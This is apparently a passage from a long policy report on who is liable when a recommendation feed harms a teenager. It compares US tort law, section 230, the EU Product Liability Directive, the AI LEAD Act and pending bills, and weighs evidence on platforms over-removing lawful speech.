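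On this reasoning, a vendor that runs the ranking model on its own servers and answers requests from the app probably qualifies for immunity. A vendor that supplies code for the app company to run in its own data centre has a weaker argument, because the app company gives users access. The vendor's immunity could therefore depend on where the software runs, which has nothing to do with who was at fault or whether the design was safe.

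Even a vendor that qualifies is protected only against claims that treat it as the publisher of someone else's content. In Massachusetts, a claim that its software kept teenagers watching regardless of content might survive, as the state's claim against Meta did.

### How the cost is shared

If the vendor and the app company are both liable, a court has to divide the damages between them. Under comparative fault, the jury assigns each party a percentage of the responsibility, and the claimant's share reduces the award. A court would hold the 15-year-old to the standard expected of a teenager, so that share would probably be small.

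The rules differ on what happens when one defendant cannot pay. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the claimant can collect the whole award from any one defendant, which can then try to recover the others' shares. In negligence cases, California applies joint and several liability to economic losses, such as hospital bills, and several liability to pain and suffering.

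Suppose a jury values the teenager's losses at $1 million, with $400,000 for treatment and $600,000 for suffering. It assigns 60% of the fault to the app company, 30% to the vendor and 10% to the teenager. Deducting the teenager's share first leaves $900,000, but the vendor is bankrupt.

| Rule | The app company pays | The family goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $600,000 | $300,000 |
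| Joint and several liability | $900,000 | $0 |
| California's mixed rule | $720,000 | $180,000 |

Under the mixed rule, the app company pays the $360,000 in treatment costs left after subtracting the teenager's 10% share, plus 60% of the $600,000 for suffering, which is another $360,000. Supporters of joint liability argue that a company that helped to cause an injury should bear the risk of its supplier's bankruptcy, because it chose the supplier and the teenager did not. Opponents object that a company with 5% of the fault can have to pay all the damages because it is the only one with money.

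The app company might also ask the jury to assign part of the fault to the uploaders. Courts generally allow this only for people who committed a legal wrong, so if the clips were lawful, the uploaders' share would be zero.

Companies often settle these questions between themselves in advance through an indemnity clause, in which one promises to cover the other's liability. The vendor's licence might require the app company to pay for any claim arising from the weights it chose. The family never signed that contract, so they can still sue the vendor, which would then claim the money from the app company. The clause doesn't protect the vendor if the app company has no money.

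Indemnities can shift the cost of harm to the firm best able to prevent it or insure against it. But a small vendor may have to accept whatever terms a giant customer offers. Bargaining power then determines who pays, and a platform that tunes its feed recklessly could make its supplier pay for the resulting harm.

### Europe's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It imposes strict liability and covers products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. (The original text said "after 9 December", but a correction made the start a day earlier, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).)

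The Directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud, and covers free apps that a company supplies in the course of business. That removes two American objections, that software is intangible and that the teenager paid nothing. The Directive doesn't cover services as such, but it counts a digital service as a component if a product needs it to perform one of its functions. An app company that tried to avoid coverage by calling its ranking a service would have to explain how the app could fill a personalised feed without it.

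The Directive does not treat information as a product, however, and its introductory text gives media files, e-books and "the mere source code of software" as examples. The clips are therefore outside its rules. The Court of Justice made a similar distinction under the old directive in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

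The feed's shift from recipes to praise of starvation is harder to classify, because the ranking software is a product but the harm came through information. The family can cite the introductory text's passage on products that learn. Under that passage, a manufacturer that designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" would remain liable for harm the behaviour causes. Courts also have to consider foreseeable use, including children's foreseeable behaviour. The company would compare the clips to the horseradish tip, but the newspaper printed the same words for everyone. Here the software selected clips for one teenager, and that selection is a feature of the product. The family has the better argument, although a claim that one particular clip was dangerous would probably fail.

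Products already on the market stay under the old rules, and it was never clear whether those rules covered software. A video app that launched in 2020 would come under the new Directive only if it counted as a new product. A substantial modification would make it one, even if the change came through an update or continuous learning. Unless product safety law sets another threshold, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and must also increase the risk or create a new hazard. Routine changes to the weights would seldom qualify. Lawyers may argue that each new version of an app is a new product anyway, and courts will have to decide.

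### Who pays under the Directive, and for what

In the running case, the app company is the manufacturer of the whole app, including any part it bought. The vendor is also liable if its component was defective and made the app defective. The family can claim the full amount from either. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the family can also claim from the importer or a representative the manufacturer appointed in the EU. A distributor becomes liable if it fails to name one of these firms, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked.

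The vendor has a defence if the defect came from the app's design or from the app company's instructions. Neither firm can reduce what it owes the family by blaming a third party, such as the uploaders, and a contract cannot limit what the family recovers. If the vendor is a small enterprise, however, the app company can agree not to reclaim the money from it.

Compensation under the Directive covers "medically recognised damage to psychological health". An eating disorder that puts a teenager in hospital clearly qualifies. Months of compulsive use and poor sleep might not qualify without a diagnosis, so the family in the running case could claim more easily than someone with K.G.M.'s main complaint.

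The European Union's rules on proof are more generous to claimants than America's. Claimants who present a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes causation if the product was defective and the injury is typical of that defect. If claimants still face excessive difficulty because of technical or scientific complexity, they need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The European Union gives machine learning as an example of complex technology. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

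These rules would help the family explain how the ranking worked, but would help less in showing that the feed caused the illness. In the earlier example of 10,000 teenagers, the chance that the feed had made the difference for any one severely ill teenager was only about one in five, which few judges would call likely. The family would still need the medical records and evidence of the order of events.

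### Which countries have adopted it

A directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late. By August 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished passing theirs, according to Reed Smith. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

Germany has since passed a bill to modernise its product liability law. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) announced a parliamentary vote for 8 October, and the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) confirmed the result that week. German law will cover apps from 9 December, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky,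 2026).

The delay matters to injured people because they generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. A teenager in Vienna would have to rely on existing Austrian law, which judges must interpret in line with the Directive as far as that law's wording allows.

National laws may also differ on how easily claimants can show excessive difficulty, which is where they most need help. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden proposed wording that could make this easier. Countries are not supposed to depart from the Directive on this point, so courts may have to decide whether that wording is valid.

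### The AI LEAD Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would divide responsibility differently. Senators Richard Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill in September 2025. Its findings mention teenagers who died after using chatbots, but it would also cover recommender systems, because its definition of an AI system includes software that makes predictions or recommendations by almost any computational method.

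A developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies a system. Developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about the product, and strictly liable for defects that make it unreasonably dangerous. A deployer is anyone who uses or operates the system. Deployers would be liable as developers only if they substantially modified the system or caused the harm by intentionally misusing it. Companies such as TikTok that write and run their own systems would be both developers and deployers.

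Under the bill, a modification is substantial only if the developer neither authorised it nor could reasonably have anticipated it, and it changes the system's purpose, function, design or use. The vendor in the running case sells software with adjustable weights and expects customers to adjust them, so doing so would not be a substantial modification. The app company could then ask the court to dismiss it from the lawsuit, as long as the vendor was also a defendant and able to pay.

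That result is hard to justify, because the app company chose the weights. The rule makes more sense for a small shop that buys a finished system and cannot check it. Senators could fix this by making deployers liable for harm from settings they choose, even when the developer expected them to choose.

The bill protects claimants if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. The deployer can then be liable in its place, and can try to recover the money from the developer. Contract terms between the two that unreasonably limit liability would be unenforceable. The rule for shared fault is less clear. It makes each firm "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" that it caused, but joint and several liability normally means that a firm can have to pay for more than its own portion.

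The bill also leaves section 230 unchanged. That statute already blocks federal claims such as those in *Force*, so a platform could use it against a claim under the new law too.

The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed it as introduced at the end of August 2026. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Hawley has also proposed a bill on attacks by AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). A House Democrat has circulated a draft that would make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

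### If the code is open source

Suppose the vendor is a group of volunteers who put their ranking code on GitHub, and the app company downloads it. The licence probably disclaims all liability. The disclaimer binds the app company, which accepted the licence, but not the teenager.

An American court might find that the volunteers had not supplied a component. In *Garcia*, Conway relied on an earlier case in which the judge held that drug companies had not supplied the labels that other manufacturers copied from theirs. The volunteers also took no part in building the app.

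The EU Directive exempts open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but makes a company that builds the software into its own product liable for the software's defects. This seems the right division, because the company earns money from its feed and can test the code before using it. The exemption does not cover code that a firm supplies for a price, or in exchange for personal data that it uses for purposes other than improving the software's security or compatibility. It is less clear whether the exemption covers X's release of its feed code, since X is a commercial company but did not charge for the code.

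The AI LEAD Act has no exception for open source. A volunteer who codes a system for other people to use counts as a developer and is strictly liable for its defects. If the volunteer could not pay, the app company could be liable instead, but the family could still sue the volunteer first.

### If the app company changed the weights

The vendor's liability could depend on how far the app company changed the weights. An engineer could run the teenager's viewing history through the software twice, once with the vendor's default weights and once with the app company's. If 4 of the next 100 recommendations praised starvation under the defaults and 30 did under the app company's weights, the vendor would argue that the app company had created most of the danger. If the figures were 28 and 30, the family could argue that the software was defective when the vendor delivered it.

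With 4 and 30, an American jury would probably assign most of the fault to the app company, and the vendor might not be liable at all. In Europe, the app company would be liable in either case as manufacturer of the app, and the vendor could use the defence that the defect came from the app's design. Under the AI LEAD Act, the app company could be dismissed from the case in both situations if the vendor had expected customers to change the weights.

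The change would make little difference under the publishing model, because section 230 protects the choice of weights. A regulator applying safety rules would ask whether the app company had assessed how the new weights would affect children before putting the weights into use.

### If the user installed somebody else's feed

Users can sometimes replace the platform's ranking. Bluesky users can subscribe to feeds by outside developers, and a browser extension can reorder a feed without the platform's help, as one did in the experiment on X. If the 15-year-old had used such a feed, its builder would be the software author and probably also the deployer. The app company would only have hosted the clips.

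The app company would then have a good defence to a product claim about the ranking, because it neither made the feed nor set its weights. Similarly, under European Union law, a manufacturer is responsible for an outside component if it authorises the connection or presents the component as part of its own product, but not merely because it made the connection technically possible. An app company that listed the feed in its own menu under "Recommended for you" would therefore have a weaker defence than one whose user had found the feed elsewhere.

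The builder might be protected too. Section 230(f)(4) could cover a feed that runs on the builder's server, though an extension that runs only on the user's own computer fits the definition less well. In Europe, a hobbyist who shared the code freely would fall within the open-source exemption. The EU's heaviest safety duties apply only to the largest platforms, so they would not cover the builder.

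Giving users a choice of feeds could therefore leave an injured teenager with nobody to sue for the ranking. That may be fair for an adult who picked the feed deliberately, but it is harder to defend for a 15-year-old who installed it because a friend recommended it, especially if the app company made installing it easy and never checked what it showed.

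## What each rule would lead platforms to do

Few people harmed by a feed will ever sue, so a liability rule works mainly by changing what companies do to avoid lawsuits. A company that expects to be held liable for its users' eating disorders can change how its feed ranks dieting clips, or it can delete every clip about dieting, including those that help people recover.

### Why a platform may delete too much

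Lawyers call the second response collateral censorship, in which a company removes other people's lawful speech because the company bears the legal risk and gains little from the speech. Felix Wu, a law professor, argues in *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity* (2011) that a speaker usually has more to gain from a post than the service carrying it. A legal risk that the speaker would accept can therefore lead the service to remove the post.

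An example with invented numbers shows when this happens. Clips about dieting, fasting and recovery earn the video app in the running case $3 million a year. Injuries that its feed causes with those clips would cost it $5 million a year in damages. Engineers could stop the feed from drifting towards starvation clips for $1 million a year. If the company deletes the whole topic, it loses the revenue but owes nothing. Fixing the ranking is better for the company than deleting the topic only if:

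revenue from the topic > cost of the fix + liability that remains after the fix

| Situation | Do nothing | Fix the ranking | Delete the topic | Company's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fix prevents 80% of the liability | −$2m | +$1m | $0 | Fix |
| The fix prevents 50% of the liability | −$2m | −$0.5m | $0 | Delete |
| The fix prevents 80%, but the topic earns only $1.5m | −$3.5m | −$0.5m | $0 | Delete |
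| The fix prevents 80%, but the company also spends $1.2m defending suits it wins | −$3.2m | −$0.2m | $0 | Delete |
| The company is immune | +$3m | +$2m | $0 | Do nothing |

The company's calculations leave out the clips' value to viewers. If that value is $10 million a year, the fix in the first row produces a total net benefit of $11 million, after subtracting the cost of the remaining injuries. Doing nothing produces $8 million, and deletion produces nothing. Liability is therefore better than immunity if it leads to the fix, but worse if it leads to deletion, even though deletion prevents every injury.

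Each liability model changes different numbers in the table. Under Section 230, the company is in the last row, where only users, advertisers or bad publicity give it a reason to act. The distributor rule makes the company liable for particular unlawful clips after a warning. This gives it a reason to remove clips quickly, even when people use complaints to silence lawful speech, but no reason to change the ranking.

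Product law and negligence do reward a company for changing its ranking, provided that juries can recognise a good change. If juries would blame the company whenever a teenager became ill after watching dieting clips, the change would remove little of the liability, as in the second row. Negligence can also discourage internal research, because lawyers may advise against research that could prove the company knew about a danger. Strict liability weakens that incentive to avoid research, because the company can lose whether or not it knew.

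A safety code with a compliance defence makes the fix more attractive to the company. If the defence removed all the remaining liability, the company would gain $2 million by adopting even the half-effective fix. Injured users would then bear the other $2.5 million of harm.

### The cheapest cost avoider

The main economic argument for making platforms pay comes from Guido Calabresi, who argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party will then take any precaution that costs less than the accident, and a court doesn't have to work out what the precaution should have been.

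Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, applied this argument to online marketplaces in *Products Liability in the Digital Age* (2022). Her main example is Amazon, which can screen sellers, withdraw dangerous goods and contact buyers, while the seller may be out of reach. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a replacement laptop battery exploded and severely burned a woman. The Hong Kong company that had sold it through Amazon never appeared in court. A California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable.

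The argument applies quite well to feeds on the question of who can act. Someone who uploads a recipe clip cannot know that it will be the first of 300 dieting clips shown to one teenager. A parent could take the phone away but usually cannot see what the feed is showing. The app company can see the whole sequence, compare it with thousands of others and test a different ranking. A vendor might be able to prevent a fault in its default settings more cheaply than the app company could, because one correction would reach all the vendor's customers.

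The argument for placing liability on whoever can most easily prevent an injury applies less well to platforms than to sellers of products. Buyers lose almost nothing of value when Amazon withdraws a battery that catches fire, but users lose lawful speech when a platform withdraws a topic. That loss should be weighed against the harm prevented, but the company will ignore it because other people bear it. Being able to prevent the injury most easily is therefore a good reason to make a platform responsible for its ranking, but a weaker reason to make it responsible for everything a ranked clip might lead someone to do.

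### What happened after FOSTA

FOSTA, a federal law enacted in April 2018, removed section 230 immunity for certain sex-trafficking claims and made it a crime to run an online service with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, closed its entire American personals section within days of the Senate's vote in March, saying that "any tool or service can be misused" and that it could not put its other services at risk. People had used the section to look for dates and friendships as well as paid sex. But the section was free, so closing it lost Craigslist little revenue, and even a small legal risk could outweigh that.

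The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Sex Trafficking* (2021) that prosecutors had brought only one case under the provision for aggravated offences by March 2021, partly because they had succeeded with older laws. It also found that much of the market had moved to sites based abroad, which made evidence harder to gather.

Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf surveyed sex workers for *Erased* (2020), a report by the advocacy group Hacking//Hustling. Of the 98 people who answered online, 72% reported greater economic instability and about a third reported more violence from clients. Hacking//Hustling recruited respondents through its own networks, and the survey cannot isolate FOSTA's effect. It had no comparison group, and the FBI had used existing laws to seize Backpage, the largest site for sex work advertisements, five days before the president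 signed FOSTA.

Craigslist's closure is better evidence of collateral censorship, because the company gave the law as its reason and acted before anyone had sued under it. The liability it feared has also turned out to be narrow. In *Jane Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026), a trafficking victim claimed that Instagram's algorithms had encouraged connections between traffickers and vulnerable people. On 3 November, the Ninth Circuit held that section 230 still barred that claim, though it sent part of the rest of Doe's case back to the trial court. The decision is not binding precedent.

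### Germany's NetzDG

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) applied in full from January 2018 until the Digital Services Act largely replaced it in 2024. Social networks with more than two million registered users in Germany had to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint, and most other unlawful posts within seven days. Fines could reach €50 million for systematic failures, rather than for a single wrong decision.

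YouTube, Facebook and Twitter removed only a minority of the items reported to them under Germany's NetzDG law, although critics had predicted that companies would delete whatever anyone reported. *An Analysis of Germany's NetzDG Law* (2019), by Heidi Tworek and Paddy Leerssen, gives the platforms' figures for the law's first six months: YouTube removed about 27% of reported items, Facebook 21% and Twitter 11%. The figures don't show how many of the removed posts were lawful, and companies often removed posts under their own rules first, without counting them as NetzDG removals. Germany later fined Facebook €2 million for under-reporting complaints.

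Two studies suggest that the law reduced hate speech. *Combating Online Hate Speech* (2021), by Raphaela Andres and Olga Slivko, compared tweets on sensitive subjects in Germany with similar tweets in Austria, which had no such law at the time. It found that the intensity of hate in the German tweets fell by about two percentage points. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (2022), by Rafael Jiménez Durán, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz, compared German towns with more and fewer users of far-right social media. It found that attacks on refugees fell by about 1% for each standard deviation of far-right social media use. Neither design can show how much lawful speech also disappeared.

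*Preventing "Torrents of Hate" or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024), a report by the Future of Free Speech, a research group that opposes broad speech restrictions, tried to measure that. It collected comments on large Facebook pages and YouTube channels, checked which had disappeared, and assessed whether those had been legal. In Germany, more than 98% of the deleted comments had been legal, but the figure for Sweden, which had no NetzDG, was about 95%. The researchers could not tell whether the platform, the page's owner or the commenter had deleted a comment. The small gap between the countries suggests that most deletion of lawful comments had causes other than NetzDG.

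The two laws suggest that how strongly platforms react depends on how the rule works. One company gave up a whole category of activity after FOSTA threatened prison and open-ended damages over it. Companies rejected most complaints under NetzDG, which gave them a procedure to follow and tolerated individual mistakes.

### Evidence closer to design duties

Both laws were about what users posted, so they are an imperfect guide to a duty about how a feed works. Britain's Children's Code, a set of data protection standards, is a closer guide. Since September 2021, it has called for online services to consider children's interests in their design and to switch off profiling by default in most cases. In *Impact of Regulation on Children's Digital Lives* (2024), Steve Wood counted 128 changes that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap announced between 2017 and 2024, more of them in 2021 than in any other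 year. They included making accounts private and turning autoplay off by default, neither of which removes a post.

This is encouraging but limited evidence that companies respond to design rules by changing their designs. Wood relied on the companies' announcements, which do not show whether children were safer, and he had been a senior official at the regulator that wrote the code. American lawsuits and bad publicity were also growing in 2021 and may have prompted some of the changes.

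The Online Safety Act has produced less encouraging results. Its children's safety duties apply to systems but refer to categories of harmful content. BBC Verify reported in the summer of 2025 that X and Reddit had hidden some posts about the wars in Gaza and Ukraine, and about a parliamentary debate on grooming gangs, from British users who had not proved their age. The Act did not require this, but a company facing a fine of up to 10% of its revenue had more reason to hide too much than too little.

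### The cost of winning a lawsuit

As the fourth row of the table shows, a company may delete a topic to avoid the cost of defending suits it would eventually win. Section 230 has kept that cost down by letting judges dismiss suits before the two sides exchange evidence. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit made this protection less dependable, in Meta and TikTok's appeal of Judge Gonzalez Rogers's rulings on the addiction lawsuits.

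In the Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), Judge Jacqueline Nguyen began with the ordinary rule that each side gets one appeal, after the case has ended. EPIC explains that without this rule, a party could make a case longer and more expensive by appealing every decision separately. An exception allows an immediate appeal if the trial judge's decision is conclusive, settles an important issue separate from the merits, and would be effectively impossible to review after a final judgment.

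Most of the argument was about the last requirement. Immunity from suit is a right not to face trial, so an appeal afterwards comes too late to protect it, but someone with only a defence to liability can have the judgment overturned later. Nguyen treated section 230 as a defence to liability because Congress had not clearly promised that defendants would not face trial. It had done so elsewhere, for example in an antitrust law that gives some defendants the right not to bear the "cost, burden, and risk of discovery and trial".

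Meta's best evidence was a sentence in section 230(e)(3): "No cause of action may be brought and no liability may be imposed" under inconsistent state law. The company argued that the first half would be pointless if the statute protected only against liability. Nguyen replied that the first half might cover suits for court orders instead of damages, and that Congress sometimes repeats itself to be safe. She conceded that her court had sometimes called section 230 an immunity from suit, but it had never had to decide whether it was one.

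The decision also failed the other two requirements. Gonzalez Rogers had allowed the failure-to-warn claims to proceed only "for now", so her ruling was not conclusive. And a court cannot apply section 230 without examining what the plaintiffs allege, so the issue was not separate from the merits.

EFF argues that Meta can afford this ruling but a community message board cannot. A small service might have to pay for discovery and a trial before an appeals court confirmed that the suit should have been dismissed at the start. To avoid that risk, it would remove users' posts when someone threatened to sue, or stop hosting users' posts altogether. EFF also points out that the full Ninth Circuit wrote in 2008 that section 230 protects websites from "having to fight costly and protracted legal battles", a passage that Nguyen did not discuss. Mike Masnick makes a similar case in Techdirt's *Ninth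 Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026). The article quotes Jeff Kosseff, who objects that Congress added the words about causes of action to prevent litigation.

Other defendants face the same rule. A restaurant sued over food poisoning cannot appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss the case, and neither can most newspapers sued for libel. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit also ended immediate appeals under California's law against lawsuits meant to silence people, a law newspapers often use. That ruling shows that the court was not singling out platforms, though EFF cites it as part of a worrying trend.

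The ruling also takes away less than its critics imply. Trial judges can still dismiss a case at the outset, as one did with the trafficking claim against Instagram. The expense falls on services that fail to get a case dismissed at that stage but would have won an immediate appeal. A trial judge can also allow an early appeal, though Gonzalez Rogers refused when Meta asked for one in this litigation.

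EFF's point about small services still has some force, because a small service, unlike a restaurant, could be sued over any of a million strangers' remarks. But an automatic appeal would help Meta as much as it would help the message board, and injured families would have to wait for the appeal to be decided. Congress could instead allow an automatic appeal only for small services, or make people who bring baseless suits pay the other side's costs.

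### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to settle the choice of model by statute.

The *Algorithm Accountability Act* (2025), introduced by Senators John Curtis (Republican) and Mark Kelly (Democrat), would amend section 230 to require platforms to take reasonable care in designing, testing and running recommender systems. The duty covers foreseeable bodily injury or death attributable at least partly to the system's "design characteristics or performance". A platform that breached this duty would lose its protection under section 230(c)(1), and the injured person could sue for compensatory and punitive damages. The *Algorithm Accountability Act One Pager* (2025), from Senator Kelly's office, compares the platform to a manufacturer whose product foreseeably causes harm, though the bill requires proof of carelessness.

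The Kids Online Safety Act would impose a duty of reasonable care towards minors. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it unanimously on 5 August 2026 (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026). The House had passed its own version in June by 267 votes to 117, but that version has no duty to reduce harm from features such as endless scroll and recommendations (Axios, *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety*, 2026). The Senate sponsors called the House bill "dead" in their chamber (Crowell & Moring, *House Advances Bipartisan Kids' Online Safety Bill, But Senate Showdown Looms*, 2026).

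Other members of Congress would end section 230 altogether. Senators Lindsey Graham, a Republican, and Richard Durbin, a Democrat, lead a bill that would repeal it two years after the bill becomes law. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill to Sunset Section 230 Immunity for Tech Companies*, Durbin presented repeal partly as a way to force the companies "to come to the table". Representative Harriet Hageman's *Sunset To Reform Section 230 Act* (2025) would end section 230 after 31 December 2026.

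Senator Chris Murphy has proposed a tax instead of liability, according to MediaPost's *Bill Would Tax Platforms That Make Algorithmic Recommendations* (2026).

| Bill | Whom it covers | What it exempts | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm Accountability Act | For-profit social media platforms with at least 1 million registered users | Feeds in date order, the first results of a search, direct messaging, and sites mainly for shopping, reviews, music, news or sport | Referred to the Senate Commerce Committee in November 2025; still listed as introduced in late August 2026 |
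| Kids Online Safety Act (Senate) | Online platforms that minors are likely to use | As introduced in 2025, material that a minor deliberately searches for | Sent to the full Senate in August 2026 |
| Sunset Section 230 Act | Every service that section 230 protects | None, apart from the two-year delay | In the Senate Commerce Committee, with no further action by June 2026 |
| Sunset To Reform Section 230 Act | Every service that section 230 protects | None | Referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in December 2025 |
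| In Real Life Act (Murphy) | Social platforms with at least $500 million in advertising revenue, taxed at 10% to 50% | Platforms that do not use personal data to promote content automatically | Announced in September 2026 |

Like the AI LEAD Act, any of these bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

Repeal would leave courts to decide whether a platform was a publisher, a distributor or something else, as they did in the Prodigy case, and courts in different states might reach different answers. Until the law was settled, a cautious company would have good reason to delete anything that looked risky. Murphy's tax would create no direct pressure to remove a topic, because deleting dieting clips, for example, would not reduce the rate. But a company that kept its personalised feed would pay the same rate whether the feed was safe or dangerous.

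### Whether a design duty becomes a duty to remove

Supporters of the Algorithm Accountability Act say it avoids collateral censorship because, as KJZZ's *Sen. Kelly's bill would target social media algorithms that promote violence, extremism* (2025) puts it, the bill targets the recommendation process "rather than the content itself". A platform could leave every post up and still comply.

The wording of the duty makes this less reassuring. The bill specifies the results to avoid, injury and death, but not the steps a company should take, and it leaves a jury to decide afterwards whether the company was careful enough. A company's lawyers would therefore ask which subjects tend to come before injuries, most obviously suicide, eating disorders, drugs and violence. Some people who post about those subjects are trying to prevent injuries.

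A neutral fix may also cost more than a topical one. Suppose the video app earns $400 million a year, and the only effective neutral change is to give less weight, throughout the app, to how long users linger. If that cuts viewing and revenue by 2%, it costs $8 million. Keeping dieting out of the feed costs at most the $3 million that the topic earns. Either change might satisfy a jury, so the company would hide the topic.

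The bill's exemptions encourage the same choice. A platform is not liable under the new duty for a clip that appears only in the first results of a search, so it is safest keeping risky subjects out of the feed but leaving them searchable. This is milder than deletion, and another uploader's clip fills the slot in the feed. But on a service where most views come from recommendations, a former patient whose recovery videos disappear from the feed loses most of her audience and may never learn why.

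The bill's protection for viewpoints would do little to help her. It prevents "the Commission" from enforcing the duty based on a user's viewpoint, but the bill relies on private lawsuits for enforcement. The First Amendment would still limit what those lawsuits could achieve, though perhaps only after years of litigation. A platform loses section 230 immunity only if it has broken the duty, so a judge could not easily rule on immunity before deciding whether the company had been careless. The million-user threshold would at least spare the smallest services the expense of these lawsuits.

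However, some design duties give platforms no reason to remove content, so critics go too far if they treat every design duty as censorship. A company cannot comply with a rule against notifications at 2am by deleting dieting clips, so the rule gives it no reason to delete them. The same is true of a rule that autoplay must start switched off, or that a feed must have a stopping point. The British changes that Wood counted were largely of this kind. These rules reduce how much people watch, and a short video that depends on autoplay will lose some viewers, but they do not single out a subject.

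Platforms are more likely to demote lawful posts if the law requires them to prevent injuries than if it requires them to take specific steps. But rules that require specific steps prevent less harm, since a feed that stops at midnight can still lead a teenager to starvation clips at six in the evening. If lawmakers want companies to address that harm too, they could make it easier to see when platforms demote lawful posts. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give uploaders reasons when they demote a post for being illegal or breaking the platform's rules. The Algorithm Accountability Act has no equivalent, so a company could demote posts on a lawful subject to protect itself from liability without telling the people who posted them.
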